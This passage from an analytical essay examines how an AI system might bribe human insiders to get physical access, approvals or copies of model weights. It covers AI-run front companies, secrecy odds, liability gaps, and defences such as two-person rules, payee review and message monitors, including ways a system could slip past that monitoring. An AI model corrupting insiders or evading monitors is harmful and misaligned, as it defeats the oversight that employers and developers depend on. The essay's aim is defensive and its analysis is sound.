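An AI system able to run a bribery scheme might have better options, such as hacking, persuasion or honest hiring. Bribery seems most useful in a middle range of ability, where a system can run a business and judge people but still can't get what it wants without an insider. If AI abilities improve quickly, systems might not stay in that range for long.

Some obstacles don't depend much on the payer's ability, though. A very capable system might still need a particular official's signature, or someone to walk into a locked building. So it is more doubtful that an AI would need to bribe someone to steal files, which it might do itself by hacking, than to get physical access or formal approval.

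A business also still needs a person. Andres Knobel, a researcher at the campaign group Tax Justice Network, points out in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that nearly every country wrote its rules for forming a company on the assumption that a person would do it. Applicants in Britain, for instance, give the name and address of each initial shareholder, and an AI system officially has neither. Luna and Manfred, the agents described earlier, both seem to fit this pattern.

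Knobel worries most about countries where an applicant can form a company entirely online. He wants every company to have at least one accountable human whose identity someone has checked in person, when the company starts and whenever it changes hands. This would inconvenience honest founders who live abroad. Knobel acknowledges that an AI system could also pay someone to be the named person. Even then, investigators would have someone to question and another possible witness to the scheme.

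### Paperwork, patience and real trade

An AI payer could be better at paperwork than Siemens's staff, who used sticky notes and wrote incriminating emails. A capable AI system could make the contract, the invoice and the report agree with one another, so an auditor who only looked for contradictions in the payer's files would miss the bribe. It would have less control over records that other people keep, such as a building's entry log or the insider's calendar.

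An AI payer might also benefit from patience. It could be an ordinary client for a long time before asking for anything improper, whereas a human manager has annual targets and may change jobs. But the AI's owner may replace the model or close the business, and Luna's lost handbook suggests that current agents would struggle to keep up a scheme for years.

Real trade is probably the advantage that carries over most directly from the human cases. A consultancy with genuine clients has a plausible source for its money and a reason to pay experts. It also has tax filings, bank statements and customers, which an investigator can examine if there is a reason to look. A payment to someone whose advice no client needed would stand out more in those records than in the accounts of a company that had never traded, which would have no normal payments to compare it with.

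### A bargain that no court will enforce

Unlike a company that pays for advice it never receives, a payer who bribes an official and gets nothing cannot sue, because the claim would amount to a confession. In *Corrupt Relational Contracting*, Lambsdorff and Teksoz (2002) found that the parties to such bargains often rely on a lawful relationship they already have. Business partners, party colleagues and friends can punish one another by withholding future orders, blocking a promotion or spoiling a reputation, and they can use the same threats to enforce a corrupt deal.

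The lawful relationship can also hide the money. German prosecutors accused a former member of parliament from Bielefeld of steering charities' building work to a company that overcharged them and shared the proceeds with him. Wages for supposedly supervising the construction helped disguise what he received.

These bargains can break down when the relationship stops being useful. In Potsdam in the 1990s, the director of a local bank branch wanted a city-owned building site, and the city's construction official was his tennis partner. The bank got the site and an early building permit, and the official got an option to buy a mansion for far less than it was worth.

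Then the mayor reorganised the construction office, and the official lost his influence there. The bank's senior managers cancelled his option. Years later, two of his friends accused the director of demanding payments in return for loans, and they had a tape. The director retaliated by revealing the mansion deal. He went to prison for 30 months, and the official lost his post.

Lambsdorff and Teksoz infer that the two men fell out because neither had anything more to gain, which is plausible but not proved. Their cases come from press reports of scandals, so they show how such bargains fail but not how many are kept.

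An AI-run consultancy could rely on its lawful business in a similar way. An insider who came to depend on a monthly fee would have a reason to keep the client happy. But a client who exists only in emails shares no friends, colleagues or history with the insider. The insider could take the money and do nothing, or demand more, and the AI system would have fewer ways to respond than a tennis partner would.

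An AI payer's main threat against an insider would be exposure. Lambsdorff and Teksoz argue that an official usually has more to lose from exposure than the private payer, so the payer gains power once the official has accepted something. They describe a Frankfurt police officer who became friendly with a brothel manager and began passing him information, including a warning of a raid. The officer also rented three flats and sublet them at twice the rent to prostitutes supplied by the manager. He could have made trouble for the brothel, but he came to depend on the manager, who could leave the flats empty. When police arrested the officer, the manager fled to Spain.

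The risk of exposure might deter an AI payer even less than it deterred that manager. The threat of prison would have no effect, but quick detection and frozen accounts might still deter it. A system that needs its business to achieve some aim would lose its money and access if someone exposed the bribe, and its owner might shut it down. Knobel's argument in ACAMS Today, that no punishment would deter an autonomous agent because it cannot go to prison, therefore goes too far.

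The payer also has to reveal what it wants at some point. Even if it already pays a technician to write market reports, it still has to ask the technician to open a server room. That improper request gives the technician a reason to suspect the payer and a chance to refuse or report it, as Dickson Yeo's planned request would have given the Army officer.

### How the number of people who know affects secrecy

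Anyone who knows about a bribe might expose it. In a simple model, each of *n* people does so with probability *q* in any year, whatever the others do. Each person then stays silent for a year with probability 1 − *q*, and the scheme stays secret for *t* years with probability (1 − *q*)^(*nt*).

If *q* is 2% and the scheme runs for five years, the chance that all six people keep the secret is 0.98^30, or about 55%. For two people, it is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The table adds two variations. In one, auditors or police also have a 5% chance each year of finding the scheme without help from anyone in it. In the other, each person is five times as likely to talk. All the numbers are invented.

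| People who know | *q* = 2% | *q* = 2%, plus 5% a year from outsiders | *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 59% |
| 2 | 82% | 63% | 35% |
| 6 | 55% | 42% | 4% |

An AI payer's biggest advantage over a company may be that it needs fewer accomplices. Many people at Siemens knew what the money was for, but an AI-run firm might need only the insider and the person whose name is on the company, who might know nothing about the bribe. The advantage over a foreign intelligence service is smaller, because the service's staff are already out of investigators' reach. An AI system that bribed ten insiders would still have at least ten people who could expose it.

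The model assumes that each person talks or stays silent independently of the others, which is doubtful because six people in one firm see the same police raid or get the same new boss. If all six would talk in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of secrecy would rise from 55% to 90%, the same as for one person. For real groups, it is probably somewhere in between.

*q* probably isn't constant either. The risk that someone talks can jump when they are in trouble, as it did with the Technip executive and the Odebrecht secretary. It may also fall over time, because a person who has stayed silent for years would have more to explain if they came forward. Even if each person's risk stayed the same, schemes with talkative members would tend to come out early, and those still secret after ten years would mostly involve people who were unlikely to talk.

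Counting only people as possible witnesses also understates the AI system's risk of being caught. The system may leave logs and messages that its developer, its owner or the company hosting it can read. If one of them checks those records regularly, it could discover the payments.

Secrecy matters less when the payer wants a single favour. Under the same assumptions, the probability that two people would keep a secret for one month is more than 99%. If the insider copies a file in that month, exposure five years later may lead to a conviction, but it won't undo the copying. Controls that act before the breach therefore matter more here than they did against bribes for long-running contracts.

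### An insider who does not know who is paying

An insider might not know that the client is an AI system, what the work is for, or that a request breaks a rule. These mistakes can have quite different legal effects.

Krook, who writes mostly about UK law, starts with the principle of the innocent agent. In an old English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know about the poison, ate some, and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, because he had used her to commit the crime. If an AI system takes the husband's place, there may be nobody to convict, since the law does not treat software as a person capable of intent.

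Someone who runs an errand for a stranger may well be innocent in this sense. An insider usually has a weaker claim to innocence, because employees know at least some of their duties. A ministry employee who sells an unpublished regulation to a consultancy knows it is unpublished, whoever the client is. The State Department employee who wrote for Yeo also sensed that he was breaking a rule.

Not knowing the purpose matters more if prosecutors want to charge the employee with helping in a larger crime. Krook cites an English ruling that a helper must at least know the essential facts of the offence. An employee who thought they were selling a commercial tip might therefore be guilty of the leak but not of helping with whatever the AI system did with it. Krook adds that deliberately asking no questions may count as a guilty state of mind, much as the FCPA treats awareness that a fact is highly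 probable as knowledge of it.

Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the tasker would be liable in each of five scenarios, including ones with a misaligned agent, a criminal user and an anonymous user. Of the 20 outcomes, the party is clearly liable in one and not liable in nine, and the other ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence. These counts make the liability gap look wider than it is, because five of the outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which current law cannot punish. A tasker who knew enough could be liable in all five scenarios.

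Krook notes that when nobody can identify the user, the tasker (the person who carried out the task) may be the only human the police can find, so the police will have a strong incentive to hold that person responsible. An employee could therefore be prosecuted alone, with no payer on trial to confirm or contradict their account.

Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. He concludes that neither the user nor the developer would be liable, since neither intended the crime. The owner of an AI-run consultancy could likewise argue that they never intended a bribe. But an owner who had seen odd payments and chosen not to investigate might well have "known" about the bribery in the FCPA's sense.

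Krook also describes an Australian approach, systems intentionality, that infers a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. A court that took this approach could ask why a company let an AI agent choose its own consultants and approve their invoices. That would partly answer whose knowledge a prosecutor has to prove when no manager has read the contract.

He goes further in his own proposals, which would make users and taskers strictly liable (liable without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for risks to society as a whole. Strict liability might encourage taskers to check their clients. But it would also punish people whom the payer had deceived, and people who expect to be punished anyway have less reason to come forward.

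### Limiting what one person can do alone

An employer can do the most about the sixth premise, that one insider can give the AI system something important. Suppose 1,000 employees can each open a sensitive system alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a bribe. If a payer approached them all, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 63%. If the employees worked in fixed pairs and both members had to agree, the chance that any pair would accept would fall to about 1 in 2,000.

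The pairing has to be outside the employees' control, because if any two of the 1,000 could act together, the chance of finding two willing people would be about 26%. These figures assume that people decide independently. Close colleagues may not, so the real benefit of fixed pairs is probably smaller.

Requiring two people is expensive, particularly on night shifts, and it slows urgent work. It can also become a formality, as it did at Siemens. It makes the most sense for a short list of acts that are hard to undo, such as copying a model's weights or turning off an alarm.

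Approaching 1,000 people would also attract attention. If one in 20 reported the offer, the employer would receive about 50 reports. Those reports would protect the employer much better if they went to someone who compared them than if 50 managers each filed one away.

### Checking the payer and the work

Insiders and employers can both check a new client by asking who controls it and which human will answer for the work. The insider should contact that person through details found independently of the client's own messages. Honest new consultancies may also have a thin website and no past customers, so a lack of history justifies more questions but not an accusation. The named human might be a stand-in who knows little, but if they can't explain what their company does, that is a warning sign.

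A consultant's report is weaker evidence of real work now than it was in the Siemens case, because an AI system can write a polished one in minutes. An employer could ask the insider to explain the advice, how long it took and who needed it, but even a good answer would not show that the payment was legitimate.

The price is easy to check but rarely settles whether a payment is a bribe, since fees for advice vary so much. The best test is to compare it with what the client pays people who have similar knowledge but no access. If a retired technician gets $300 for a report and a current employee gets $3,000, the client may be paying for the employee's position rather than the knowledge.

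Employers can also compare fees with what the insider did at work, as an investigator could have done with Teva's bonuses and the drug registrations. A single match is weak evidence, because if an inspector makes one decision a month that affects a client, a payment made on a random day has about a 23% chance of falling in the week after one. Several matches in a row are much harder to explain as coincidence, but there won't be a series if the payer wants only one favour.

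The owner of an AI-run business can check for bribes from the paying side by reviewing each new individual the agent wants to pay. Krook doubts that people can review an agent's decisions, because it makes so many that reviewing them would drastically slow the work. That is a good objection to reviewing every decision, but it is much weaker here, since most small businesses add few new individuals to the people they pay. The agent should not be able to approve the payee itself or alter the log.

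AI companies can also check the messages. Dassanayake and colleagues propose having a second AI system read what the first one writes to employees. They expect this to work best against inducement, because an offer usually has to be explicit. They also suggest removing personal details about staff from the system's memory and training employees to report offers. At the time of their proposal, nobody had tested these measures against manipulation. The monitoring would not help if the AI system emailed employees from a business the company didn't know about.

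### Second jobs and privacy

Several of these checks depend on employees declaring outside work, because the employer otherwise doesn't know who the client is. The burden falls mostly on honest people, such as technicians with weekend jobs, officials who teach, and engineers who advise friends' companies. As the earlier calculations showed, nearly everyone a check flags will be innocent, so a match should lead to a conversation, not discipline.

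A complete ban on outside work would be simpler to enforce, but it would drive away people with valuable skills and encourage others to hide their outside work. It could also increase the risk, since a legitimate second income can keep an employee out of the kind of debt Yeo's handlers told him to ask about.

Asking about relatives is more intrusive. JPMorgan's hiring of clients' children and Teva's deal with an official's wife are reasons to ask, but the relatives never agreed to give an employer their details. A fair rule would apply only to jobs in which one person could do serious harm. Employees would disclose who pays and who controls the payer, without having to provide bank statements, and someone other than their manager would review the answers. The employer should delete the answers after a fixed period, partly because a list of staff with their outside incomes and family connections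 would help anyone looking for someone to bribe.

### Making it easier to back out

In the table above, raising each person's yearly chance of talking from 2% to 10% reduces a two-person scheme's chance of lasting five years from 82% to 35%. *Making corrupt deals* (Lambsdorff, 2009) asks how to make corruption as difficult as possible. A reviewer of Lambsdorff's book concluded that reform should make betrayal more likely, for example by rewarding corrupt people who supply information.

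This could mean punishing insiders less if they report an improper request early, even if they have already taken money. The Frankfurt officer might have accepted such an offer before he rented the flats. The offer would also weaken the threat of exposure, which may be the best hold an AI payer has over someone it has never met.

If an employer offers leniency to employees who confess, some people would take a bribe knowing they could confess later, and some might falsely report a bribe offer to damage a colleague or a rival firm. The employer could limit such bribe-taking by making employees give up the money and by offering leniency only to those who confess before any serious breach. It could limit false reports by requiring evidence, such as the messages or the payment record, before acting against anyone else.
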